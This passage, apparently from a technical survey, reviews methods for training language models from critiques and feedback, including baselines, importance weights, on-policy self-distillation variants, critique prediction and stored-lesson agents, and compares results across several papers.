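Comparing the second attempts with the first attempts avoids this. If all eight first attempts fail and all eight second attempts succeed, the usual baseline gives each of the second attempts an advantage of 0, while the first-attempt baseline gives each an advantage of 1. That advantage shrinks only as the model learns to succeed without critique.

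In tests on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, the first-attempt baseline gave better results than the usual one. Both did better than rejection sampling, which has no baseline and so doesn't use failed second attempts.

### Three experiments that disagree about weights

When Song and colleagues added importance weights to their method, training became unstable, even with two ways of clipping the weights. But when Agrawal and colleagues left the weights out, the size of the updates rose sharply and the reward collapsed. In ICRL, leaving them out lowered the scores but caused neither problem.

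| | Song and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Logic puzzles and mathematics | Very hard mathematics problems | Household tasks, shopping, search and mathematics |
| Help in the context | The failed attempt and a critique | The opening of a solution | A critique |
| Baseline | Average of first attempts | Average of guided attempts | Average of first and revised attempts |
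| Limit on the weight | Two kinds of clipping | Clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 | Cap of 2 |
| Effect of using weights | Instability | Prevented collapse | 2 points higher |

The amount of help in the context could explain part of the disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if each token of guidance changes the log-probability of the next output token by at most η, the variance of that output token's weight is at most e^(2nη) − 1 for n tokens of guidance. With η = 0.01, the limit is about 2.3 for 60 tokens and nearly 500 million for 1,000. By the end of training, ICRL's critiques averaged 57 tokens on household tasks and 94 on shopping, and the solver did not see its failed attempt. Song and colleagues' model saw both a critique and an entire failed attempt, so its weights could be far noisier. But this limit is a worst case, and a single decisive word in a critique can change the log-probability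 by more than η.

The limits on the weights also differ more than the word "clipping" suggests. Agrawal and colleagues put the whole ratio inside GRPO's usual clipping rule. For a successful attempt, this rule ignores tokens with a ratio above 1.2. For a failed attempt, it ignores tokens with a ratio below 0.8 and sets no upper limit. Following the published formulas, these are the multipliers that three kinds of token would get in the first update after sampling:

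| Probability without and with help | ICRL | Agrawal and colleagues, success | Agrawal and colleagues, failure | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 and 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 and 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 1 |

The middle row suggests why leaving out the weights might cause a collapse. In ordinary training, a token from failed attempts becomes less probable and soon stops appearing in new attempts, so training stops lowering its probability. With guidance, the token keeps appearing because the guidance still makes it likely, and training without weights can lower its unaided probability indefinitely. A weight prevents this because it shrinks along with the unaided probability. Agrawal and colleagues saw a widening gap in log-probability as their unweighted run collapsed.

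Song and colleagues' baseline partly protects against the same problem. When all the first attempts fail, the baseline is zero, so failed second attempts have an advantage of zero and training does not make them less likely. All the first attempts would usually fail on problems as hard as those Agrawal and colleagues chose.

But the baseline cannot be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues also ran an unweighted version with the usual baseline, which trains the model away from failed second attempts, and it still beat rejection sampling. The reinforcement learning they added on first attempts may have stabilized this version. Agrawal and colleagues' model had almost no unaided successes to learn from, so nearly all of its updates depended on guided attempts.

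It is harder to explain why Song and colleagues' clipped runs were unstable. One of their two methods keeps every weight between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which would raise a weight of 0.025 to 0.8 if ε were 0.2. With such a narrow range, the method should behave much like the unweighted version, which was stable. None of the three papers varies the baseline, the guidance length and the weight limit on the same set of tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.

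Li and colleagues' own method, *MulFeRL*, raises a further doubt about how much the correction matters. When every first attempt at a problem fails, *MulFeRL* gives the model feedback and lets it try again, for several rounds if necessary, then updates the model with the feedback still in the context. It averaged 46.3 on the benchmarks where Critique-GRPO averaged 42.8. The methods differ in several other ways, including the number of rounds and where the feedback appears, so this result does not show that keeping the feedback is better. But removing the critique is evidently not the only way to improve benchmark scores substantially.

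## Using the critique to grade each token of the first attempt

Training can also use a critique without a second attempt. The same model, with the critique added to its context, recomputes the probability of each token in the first attempt. Tokens that become less probable are likely mistakes, and training makes them less probable even when the critique is absent. The first attempt came from π(y | q), the policy that training is meant to improve, so this approach avoids the importance weights that cause problems with corrected attempts.

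Researchers call this method *on-policy self-distillation*. The student writes the text, and the same model, given extra information, acts as a teacher that scores it. In many experiments, that information is a worked solution to the problem rather than a critique of the attempt. The distinction matters because most reported failures involve worked solutions.

### How SDPO works

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. The model, as the student, answers a query several times, and the environment returns feedback f on each answer, such as an error message. The same model, as the teacher, then rescores the tokens of each answer with the feedback in its context. If another answer to the same query succeeded, the context can include that answer too. Rescoring is much faster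 than writing a new answer, so it adds little training time.

Write y_<t for the tokens before position t. The loss for one answer is

sum over t of KL( π(· | q, y_<t) ‖ π(· | q, f, y_<t) ).

Training changes only the first distribution and treats the second as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Minimising this loss amounts to reinforcement learning in which every possible next token a has its own advantage:

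A_t(a) = ln π(a | q, f, y_<t) − ln π(a | q, y_<t).

In the jacket example, the advantages on the results page are:

| Next action | Without the critique | With the critique | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the top result | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| Set the price filter | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

Unlike GRPO's advantages, SDPO's differ from token to token and do not vanish when the whole group fails. SDPO can raise the filter's probability even if the agent has never chosen it. But the update weights each token's advantage by the student's own probability for that token, so a correct action that the student gives a very low probability is reinforced only weakly.

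Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the advantages are also a biased guide to earning more reward, because they depend on how the model interprets the feedback. If the model misreads a critique, training reinforces the misreading.

### The "Don't include n" example

In a small demonstration, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote a function whose only line was `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so this code includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n."

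With the feedback in its context, the model gave almost the same probabilities as before to most of the function, and the changes were mainly where the code sets the end of the range. Suppose that after `range(1, n`, the probability of a plus sign fell from 0.95 to 0.10, while that of a closing bracket rose from 0.04 to 0.88. The two tokens' advantages would be about −2.25 and +3.09, and training would move the model towards `range(1, n)`. The tokens of the function's name would have advantages near zero, whereas GRPO would have penalised them as much as the mistake.

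The model worked out from a three-word critique which part of its code to change, without seeing a corrected program. But finding the right tokens does not show whether the critique was worth learning. The original answer correctly followed the original request, which asked for the numbers from 1 to n. A model that learned this correction permanently might leave out n for the next user, who probably wants it.

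### Results on programming problems

The main test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Fine-tuning the model on successful answers it had written when shown the feedback gave 42.7%. During training, the programs ran against a random half of each problem's tests, while the reported scores use all of them. Because the problems were the same, the scores measure how well the model learned them, not how well it would do on new ones.

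Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw, over a slightly shorter run:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error messages are the closest of these to a critique, but by themselves they produced a student no better than one trained with GRPO. SDPO's lead over GRPO came from combining them with solutions the model had found itself. Adding error messages to those solutions left the teacher's accuracy unchanged but raised the student's by almost 6 points, so a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its student will learn. Showing the teacher the failed attempt did harm, because the teacher tended to reproduce it.

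Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO comes simply from having feedback. When the researchers gave every token in an attempt the average of that attempt's token advantages, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

The method also needs a stable teacher and a capable model. When the teacher was always the latest version of the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. With a teacher frozen at the start, accuracy reached 48.8%, and with one updated slowly to track the student, it was slightly higher. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family, SDPO did worse than GRPO, presumably because the model could not use the feedback well enough to grade its own work.

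### Training on one hard question

Hübotter and colleagues then trained on single questions that the model almost never solves. On the nine hardest, 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a success. The model made 16 attempts, received feedback on each, updated its weights and started again from the question alone. GRPO could learn nothing here until a first success arrived by luck. This is how often each method found a solution within 2,750 attempts:

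| Method | 9 very hard questions | 19 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Earlier feedback kept in the context | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |

On the very hard questions, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22% chance of success. Its final lead over independent attempts amounts to about one question in nine, and there was one question that only SDPO solved, after 321 attempts.

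Before training, the model failed every attempt at 78% of these questions, even with feedback in its context. A method that trains on successful second attempts would have had almost no examples to learn from. SDPO could still make progress because a model can recognise that one step was wrong without being able to write a complete solution. The successful attempts came from the model working without the critique, so the feedback had changed what it could do unaided, at least on the questions it solved.

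### Models that cite a solution they cannot see

The results are worse when the teacher has a worked solution. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, which also contains the mutual-information proof, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that combine images and text. The teacher saw reasoning written by a much larger model. The student's accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. The student also showed clear leakage. Over 100 steps, it referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that was not in its context. In one answer about a sample mean, it calculated a result, then wrote that the reference solution said "No" and started doubting its own calculation.

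The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly and then stayed near its starting value. When the teacher was instead a larger model with no extra information, the divergence fell steadily.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the part of the loss that the student cannot remove. In the example of the two jacket cuts, once the student reaches the average of 0.5, one customer's update pushes it up towards 0.9 and another's pushes it down towards 0.1. These opposing pushes cancel on average but never get smaller. Early in training, the useful movement towards the average is larger than these opposing pushes. Later, only the opposing pushes remain, and the student can reduce its loss only by memorising which solution goes with which query.

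That could explain the falling accuracy, but the phrase "reference solution" may have a simpler cause. Any teacher with a solution in its prompt is more likely to mention one, whatever the solution says. Averaging over teachers therefore doesn't remove this tendency, and a student that perfectly matched the average teacher would have it too.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, saw a similar rise and fall with a separate, stronger teacher. Giving hints to only the teacher or only the student helped at first, but performance later declined and the student's outputs became less varied. To separate differences in skill from differences in information, they compared the teacher's and student's probabilities when both could see the hint, so any remaining difference could not come from only one of them having it. When they left out the 20% of tokens with the largest such differences, the student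 made only about half the usual gain by step 100. Leaving out a random 20% had little effect.

### Letting the reward set the direction

The remedy in *Self-Distilled RLVR* is to stop using the teacher as a target. The reward decides whether an attempt's tokens become more or less probable, and the teacher only adjusts by how much. Let A be the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, and let r_t be the teacher's probability for token t divided by the student's. The token's new advantage is

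A × w_t, where w_t = r_t if A is positive and 1/r_t if A is negative,

with w_t kept between 0.8 and 1.2. If the attempt succeeded, tokens that the teacher favours get more credit. If it failed, tokens that the teacher disfavours get more blame.

In the failed jacket attempt, A was about −0.58. The teacher's probability for opening the top result was 0.05 and the student's was 0.70, so 1/r_t is 14, which the upper limit reduces to 1.2. The action's advantage becomes −0.70. If the teacher finds a sensible search term twice as likely as the student does, its weight would be 0.5, which the lower limit raises to 0.8. Its advantage would then be −0.46. Both advantages remain negative because w_t is never negative.

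This gives up one of the main attractions of SDPO, since the teacher has nothing to adjust when every attempt in a group fails.

On five benchmarks of visual reasoning, the new method averaged 56.2%, against 53.9% for GRPO, 52.7% for SDPO, 52.5% for self-distillation from solutions and 51.5% for the untrained model. The two self-distillation methods followed their original recipes and used a learning rate ten times higher than the others, which may have hastened their decline. The new method blends its weights with plain GRPO, equally at first, then fading to GRPO alone by step 50 of 200. The teacher can therefore change a token's advantage by at most 10%, and only early in training. A lead of more than 2 points over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small change, so the experiment is worth repeating.

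### Good solvers that make poor teachers

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, measured both how much extra information helped a teacher and how its student did afterwards. They took 725 competition mathematics problems and turned each verified solution into three kinds of help for a 4-billion-parameter model. The teacher's score is the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts, and the student's score is its result on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, with no help:

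| Help given to the teacher | Teacher, 725 problems | Student, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% (untrained model) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

The two columns use different problems, so subtracting one from the other does not give a critique gap. The exam has only 30 problems, and the students solved about one to three fewer than the untrained model. In the main experiments, self-distillation from solutions matched the untrained model, both on this exam and on the average of four exams. The evidence that the teacher's large gains did not carry over to the student is therefore stronger than the evidence that training made the student worse.

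These students also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had none. To see where such habits come from, Du and colleagues looked at the tokens on which teacher and student differed most. About 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total difference in log-probability. At the largest differences, they had a teacher continue the student's text, with help that laid out the solution as a graph of steps. Within 16 tokens, 507 continuations mentioned the hidden graph and 64 showed signs of correcting a mistake. So the tokens with the most influence on training were often ones where the teacher was about to mention help that the student couldn't see.

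Their own method, AOPSD, makes two changes. The teacher sees only the steps of the solution that the student has already reached, plus the next ones it could take. And where teacher and student differ greatly, the method checks how surprising the teacher's next few words are to a student without help. If L is the average surprise per token, in nats, the token's weight is

(L/β) × e^(1 − L/β).

The weight peaks at 1 when L equals β. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.25 when L is 0.1, where the teacher adds little to what the student already predicts. It falls to about 0.20 when L is 4. In an audit of 15,043 continuations, 91% of those with L of at least 4 involved leakage.

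AOPSD averaged 72.5% on four exams, compared with 68.4% for GRPO and 65.9% for ordinary self-distillation. On three of the exams, replacing the full graph with the partial one raised the average from 62.2% to 68.9%. The partial graph still comes from a solution, but like a critique, it depends on what the student wrote.

### Why a solution is a poor grader

A solution shows one way to reach the answer, but not where a particular attempt went wrong. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher can find the mistake on its own while scoring the tokens. They collected wrong attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems and had language models mark the sentences that contained errors. Then they compared how the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error with how they changed in correct parts of the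 same attempt.

The table gives the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model scoring its own attempts, in standard deviations of the attempt's normal variation. A negative number means that the teacher made the student's tokens less probable after the error, as a useful grader should:

| What the teacher saw | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
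| Critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| Critique by the same small model | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

The teacher barely responded to errors when given a reference solution. Its scores did not reliably separate correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem, even when averaged over a whole attempt. It responded clearly when given a critique from GPT-5.2 instead. On the logic puzzles, its most probable continuation was a word such as "Wait" or "Actually" at 24% of the tokens after an error with the critique, compared with 5% with the solution.

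GPT-5.2 had the same reference solution as the teacher. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error requires comparing the attempt with the solution line by line, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while scoring tokens. But GPT-5.2 is also far more capable than the small model, and the benefit of writing a critique depends on whether the critic can find the mistake. When the small model wrote its own critiques, it quoted a sentence near a marked error in only about a fifth of the attempts, and the scores hardly improved. A 32-billion-parameter model's own critiques worked better on mathematics, at −0.39 and −0.42.

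### Step-by-step critiques against solutions

These measurements concern the scores that training would use, and a better score does not necessarily produce a better student. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared the students produced by training the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in three ways on 282 mathematics problems. A separate 32-billion-parameter critic received the reference solution and the student's attempt. It copied the attempt's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones, keeping as close as possible to the student's approach.

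| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Teacher with the reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Teacher with the step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

Using the critique gave an average accuracy 5.27 points higher than using the solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. The test had 30 problems with 12 answers to each, so 5.27 points is 19 answers out of 360. The researchers also used those same 30 problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure, which tends to inflate all the scores. The result favours critiques but needs a larger test.

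The token scores may explain the difference. Even when the student's attempt was entirely correct, a teacher with the reference solution lowered the probability of almost every token, because the solution was worded differently and took another route. Training then discouraged good reasoning because it was phrased differently. When the teacher had the critique instead, the correct steps had positive advantages, and the negative advantages clustered around the error.

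The critic had to copy out the correct steps. If it wrote only "This step is correct", the teacher had no text to match and lowered the probability of the correct step as well. In SDPO, by contrast, showing the teacher the whole failed attempt made the student worse, probably because the teacher could copy the error too. Kara and Ersoy's critic copied the text only as far as the error and then supplied a correction.

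The critique is partly a solution itself. When an attempt was hopeless from the start, the critic wrote a complete alternative, and the token scores looked much like those from a reference solution.

### Solutions in the model's own words

If differences in wording cause the problem, a solution that the model wrote itself should make a better reference. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. On three mathematics exams, Qwen3-8B averaged 20.8% before training, 37.2% after learning from a teacher with reference solutions, and 48.8% when the teacher instead had one of the model's own correct attempts. But the last version used eight attempts per problem instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

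A more careful comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model and kept the number of attempts fixed. The researchers trained it for a while to obtain a stronger "future" version, then started again from the original and used the future version to produce solutions, to act as teacher, or both:

| Teacher | With the student's correct attempt | With the future model's correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.5% | 23.3% |
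| Future model | 34.1% | 41.3% |

Each teacher did best with a solution from the same version of the model. A solution from the stronger model made the original model a worse teacher. Worked solutions can evidently be useful even without a critique, and in both experiments the students did much better than the untrained model.

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang and colleagues found that the content of the reference had a much smaller effect. When they replaced a polished solution with one of the same length from a different problem, performance fell by about 2 points, based on a single run of each.

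They also showed that the same reference can help or harm depending on what the student writes. With all three kinds of reference they tried, students did better than the untrained model after practising on short, direct answers, but worse after practising on long reasoning.

One possible reason is that a teacher model given the answer has no need to express uncertainty. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs? (2026)* reports that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty, and long reasoning often depends on stopping to reconsider. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which privileged information made reasoning models worse by up to a relative 17% but improved models trained to answer directly. However, when Zhang and colleagues stopped penalising words such as "wait", the students used them about as often as before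 and scored no better. Although these tests covered only short answers, the loss of hesitation words is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Which information helps agents

Most of these experiments use mathematics, where an attempt is a single piece of text. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of privileged information on agents that did simulated household chores, operated apps and handled customer service requests. Some teachers saw a successful trajectory from a stronger model. Others saw hints made from such a trajectory, such as a summary, a checklist of requirements or a "skill" that combined general strategies with an analysis of mistakes.

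Full trajectories generally taught the students more than hints did, although the mathematics results might suggest the opposite. Perhaps an agent's commands can vary less in wording than a written proof can. A trajectory can also include observations from the environment, and adding these helped the models that answer directly. Among the hints, skills were usually the best. None of the 16 was a critique written for the attempt being scored, so the experiment does not compare critiques with solutions.

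Zou and colleagues also looked for ways to predict, before training, which information would help the students. One measure is how much the information raises the teacher's success rate. Its rank correlation with the students' results was between 0.81 and 0.96 on the app tasks, but on the household tasks it was 0.46 for one model and negative for the other two. On those tasks, a teacher could copy the final action from the trajectory without carrying out the steps before it.

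A better measure was how much more the information lowered the probability of the student's tokens at mistaken steps than at the same positions in other attempts. This measure correlated positively with the students' results in all nine combinations of model and task, though the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. Much the same property distinguished critiques from solutions in Maniparambil and colleagues' experiment.

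### Training the teacher to read feedback

These methods all rely on the teacher's existing ability to interpret its input. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) also train that ability in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*. They found that during SDPO training, the teacher became worse at distinguishing the student's correct and incorrect answers, which left the student with less to learn.

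Their method, VPD, alternates between two kinds of update. In the first, it scores each answer by

ln π(y | q, f) − ln π(y | q),

and trains the teacher to give higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to failed ones. In the second, the student learns from the improved teacher as in SDPO. The best schedule had one teacher update for every five student updates.

On LiveCodeBench v6, VPD reached 49.6%, SDPO 47.3% and GRPO 45.6%. SDPO led GRPO by less than 2 points, compared with almost 8 in the original experiment, mainly because GRPO did better. On science questions, when Qwen3-8B wrote critiques of its own failed answers, the trained students averaged 78.1% with VPD and 74.9% with SDPO. Both scores are slightly higher than when the teacher saw one of the model's successful answers instead.

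Training the teacher did not prevent every failure. When Li and colleagues started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, SDPO's performance collapsed to near zero, and VPD only delayed the collapse. The same happened when they trained on difficult mathematics problems. In both cases GRPO, which uses only the reward as feedback, performed best.

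## Self-critique, stored lessons and long tasks

For an agent, "without critique" can mean three things. The agent may have no outside critic but criticise its own attempts. It may have no critic at all but start each task with lessons saved from earlier ones. Or it may get a single attempt with neither self-critique nor saved lessons. Only this last case tests the critique-free policy, π(y | q).

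### One agent, three tests

Suppose the developer of the jacket agent adds a review step and a notes file. In the review step, the agent compares the item in its basket with the request before paying. The notes file holds lessons from past complaints, such as "Filter by price first", which a program pastes into later contexts. The weights stay the same, so the agent still sets the price filter unprompted in 20% of sessions. Suppose the review step catches and corrects three quarters of the remaining mistakes, and the saved lesson raises the filter's probability to 0.90:

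| Test | What the context contains | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | The request, then the agent's own review of its basket | 80% |
| Stored lesson | The request and the saved note | 90% |
| Neither | The request | 20% |

This agent does well on the first two tests and fails the third. It may still be a good product if the developer can always supply the notes and the review. But the review helps only while the agent can still undo its mistake, and the program has to find the right note for the notes to help. The scores on the first two tests aren't evidence that the model has learned from the complaint, because its weights never changed.

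### Rewarding a critic for the next attempt

ICRL's critic, which shares its weights with the solver, reads a failed attempt and writes a few short tips. Its reward depends on what the solver does next. If the next attempt succeeds, the critic earns 1. Otherwise it earns

reward of the next attempt − reward of the failed attempt.

Suppose a shopping attempt scored 0.5. A critique earns 1 if it leads to a perfect purchase, 0.25 if it leads to a score of 0.75, and −0.25 if it leads to a score of 0.25. On household tasks, where every attempt scores 0 or 1, a critique earns 1 if the retry succeeds and 0 if it fails.

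A critique therefore gets no reward for sounding sensible. But a useless critique can still get a reward of 1 by luck, when a blind retry would have succeeded anyway. Training has to average out this noise over many critiques.

To test the critic, Lin and colleagues kept the trained 8-billion-parameter solver and changed only the model that criticised it:

| Critic | Household tasks | Tokens per critique | Shopping | Tokens per critique |
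|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 90.5% | – | 76.0% | – |
| ICRL's own critic, 8 billion parameters | 95.0% | 57 | 78.5% | 94 |
| OSS-20B | 95.0% | 922 | 79.0% | 975 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.5% | 527 | 80.0% | 418 |

ICRL's critic did about as well as much larger models while writing far less. Its tips repaired nearly half of the household failures but only about a tenth of the shopping failures. The comparison somewhat favours ICRL's critic, because the solver had trained on tips in its style. The table doesn't include a retry without tips, so some of the improvement over a single attempt may come from trying again. It also omits an untrained critic of the same size, which would show how much the critic learned from training.

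With more rounds of self-critique, success reached 98% on household tasks and 83.5% on shopping, so even an agent trained to work without critiques can gain from writing its own. But ICRL's critic runs only after a failure, and its prompt includes the attempt's reward, so the agent still relies on an outside source to judge whether it succeeded. A shopping agent in ordinary use would not get that judgment before the customer complained.

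### Learning by predicting the critique

Song and colleagues found a different use for critiques, which they call *feedback modelling*. After each attempt y at a query q, an outside critic writes a critique c. The model then trains to predict that text, with the loss

−ln π(c | q, y, an instruction to criticise).

This is ordinary next-word training on the critic's words. It does not reward the model for a better answer or show it one. Song and colleagues simply added this loss to multi-turn GRPO, which leaves the critique in the prompt and by itself had improved single attempts little on most tasks. The table gives the results of a single unaided attempt, with their other method, training on corrected attempts, for comparison:

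| Task | Multi-turn GRPO | With critique prediction | Training on corrected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.352 | 0.880 | 0.802 |
| Shortest Path | 0.384 | 0.905 | 0.830 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0.976 |
| MATH500 | 0.523 | 0.567 | 0.548 |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 6.41 | 8.40 | 8.80 |

Training models to predict criticism more than doubled their scores on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path. It also did better than training on corrected attempts on every task here except story writing.

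This is probably because the same weights produce both the critiques and the answers. To predict a critique such as "This jacket costs 95 dollars, but the limit was 80", a model has to compare the price with the limit, and it needs the same comparison when choosing a jacket. Training it to predict such critiques could strengthen whatever part of the network makes the comparison.

Song and colleagues give a more formal version of this argument. If a model succeeds with probability ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the update from rewards. The untrained model would need about 17 attempts on Knights and Knaves and about 1,000 on Binary Matrix. The few successes may also change only a narrow part of what the network represents. A critique gives the model many words to predict after every failure, and training on them can change parts that the rewards barely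 affect.

The proof assumes a simplified model, a fixed set of attempts, and critiques that cover enough different aspects of the task. It explains how predicting critiques could help, but not why it helped so much on these puzzles. Sharing weights also does not guarantee a benefit, since a model could learn to recognize an overpriced jacket after choosing it without learning to check prices first.

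Feedback modelling improved self-critique too. Song and colleagues let the trained models criticise and revise their own answers for up to five rounds. On mathematics, rewarding critiques for the success of the next attempt, much as ICRL does, barely changed how much revision helped. Adding the prediction loss made revision help substantially more, though the improvement levelled off after a few rounds. An outside critic's text may teach a model what to look for in a way that a reward for the next attempt does not.

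### How an agent saves and retrieves lessons

The *Reflexion* agent kept its last few reflections while it retried one task. Newer agents build up a larger store of lessons and search it for any that might help with a new task. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this while it trains.

After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. The program stores the lesson with the original request, the attempt and its outcome. It also gives the lesson a usefulness score u, which starts at 0.5. Each time the agent uses the lesson, u moves towards 1 if the attempt succeeds and towards 0 if it fails.

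For a new task, the program measures how similar the request is to each stored one, from the angle between numerical representations of the two texts. It discards any lesson with a similarity s below 0.4 and ranks the rest by

αs + (1 − α)(u + √(ln N / n)),

where n is the number of times it has retrieved this lesson, N is the total number of retrievals, and α sets the importance of similarity. The square root is a bonus for lessons that the agent has rarely tried.

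Suppose α is 0.5 and the program has made 100 retrievals. The lesson "Filter by price first" has a similarity of 0.8, a usefulness of 0.7 and 20 retrievals, so it scores about 0.99. "Check the delivery charge" has a similarity of 0.7, a usefulness of 0.5 and only 2 retrievals, so it scores about 1.36. The program ranks the delivery lesson first, then uses the result of the attempt to update that lesson's usefulness.

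The bonus mattered in tests on *WebShop*. A version of GRPO without stored lessons succeeded 74.7% of the time. Adding lessons chosen by similarity alone lowered this to 70.1%, and choosing them by similarity and usefulness lowered it to 69.5%. With the bonus, success rose to 78.6%. A store of true and relevant lessons can evidently make an agent worse if the program keeps retrieving the same few.

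### What happens when the memory is withheld

Storing and retrieving lessons does not change the model's weights, but RetroAgent trains the model with GRPO while it does this. Half of the attempts in each GRPO group include retrieved lessons and half do not, so training also directly improves the policy when it acts without critique.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained agents on *WebShop* with and without retrieval. The table gives success in one attempt:

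| Agent | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 66.9% |
| RetroAgent | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| RetroAgent, also trained to reflect | 82.3% | 77.1% |

Withholding the memory lowered performance by only 2 to 5 points and left both agents about 10 points ahead of GRPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training had largely absorbed the feedback into the weights.

Other experiments in the paper make this less clear. RetroAgent also changes how GRPO adds up rewards over an attempt, and that change alone, with no lessons, gave 74.7%. Adding a reward for partial progress, still with no lessons, gave 79.7%, slightly more than either version of RetroAgent scored without its memory. The agents learned to shop better unaided, but there is no sign that they learned it from the lessons. Isolating the lessons' effect would require a comparison with an agent trained in the same way but with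 an empty memory.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent can become brittle when it relies on memory that is later unavailable. To address this, *RetroAgent* always includes some attempts without lessons. *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) includes retrieved experience in more of the attempts early in training and then reduces that share, much like the fading hints in mathematics training.

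### From reflection to unaided success

Another approach uses reflections during training and drops them afterwards. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model makes a first attempt. If the result is poor, it writes a reflection and tries again with only the task and the reflection in its context. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection. The reflection receives the second attempt's reward.

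In the last step, the model learns to imitate its successful second attempts without the reflection in its prompt. The loss is −ln π(y₂ | q) for each second attempt y₂ that earned a reward above zero. These attempts are off-policy because the model wrote them with the reflection in view. Shi and colleagues therefore also use clipping, a KL penalty and importance sampling to keep training stable.

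Shi and colleagues compared this with GRPO, giving GRPO ten attempts per task and their own method five first and five second attempts. They tested two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, without telling the models the rules, and a question-answering task that requires searching. The table gives the final reward, from 0 to 1. In the version without reflections, the model saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to improve:

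| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | Without reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, search | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo3-7B, search | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The gains were largest on puzzles with unknown rules. These puzzles favour internalisation because a symbol means the same thing in every puzzle of that kind, so the model can use a reflection about its meaning in later attempts without being told again. Every score fell without the reflections, so their content clearly mattered. But on Sokoban, Qwen3-4B made most of its gain even without them, so a second look at the failed attempt also helped. The main experiments never remove the imitation step, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement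 depended on it.

The method also stores successful reflections and shows them to the model when it writes new ones. Removing this store made little difference in most cases and raised Olmo3-7B's Sokoban score from 0.20 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak model may save inaccurate reflections early and keep reusing them.

Training an agent to imitate its second attempts works only if some of them succeed. When Light and colleagues adapted this method as a baseline, failed retries contributed nothing to training. Their own method, ROFT, trains on the model's accounts of its failures whether or not a retry succeeds, so it could be useful on tasks so long that the agent rarely completes them.

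### Finding the mistake in a long attempt

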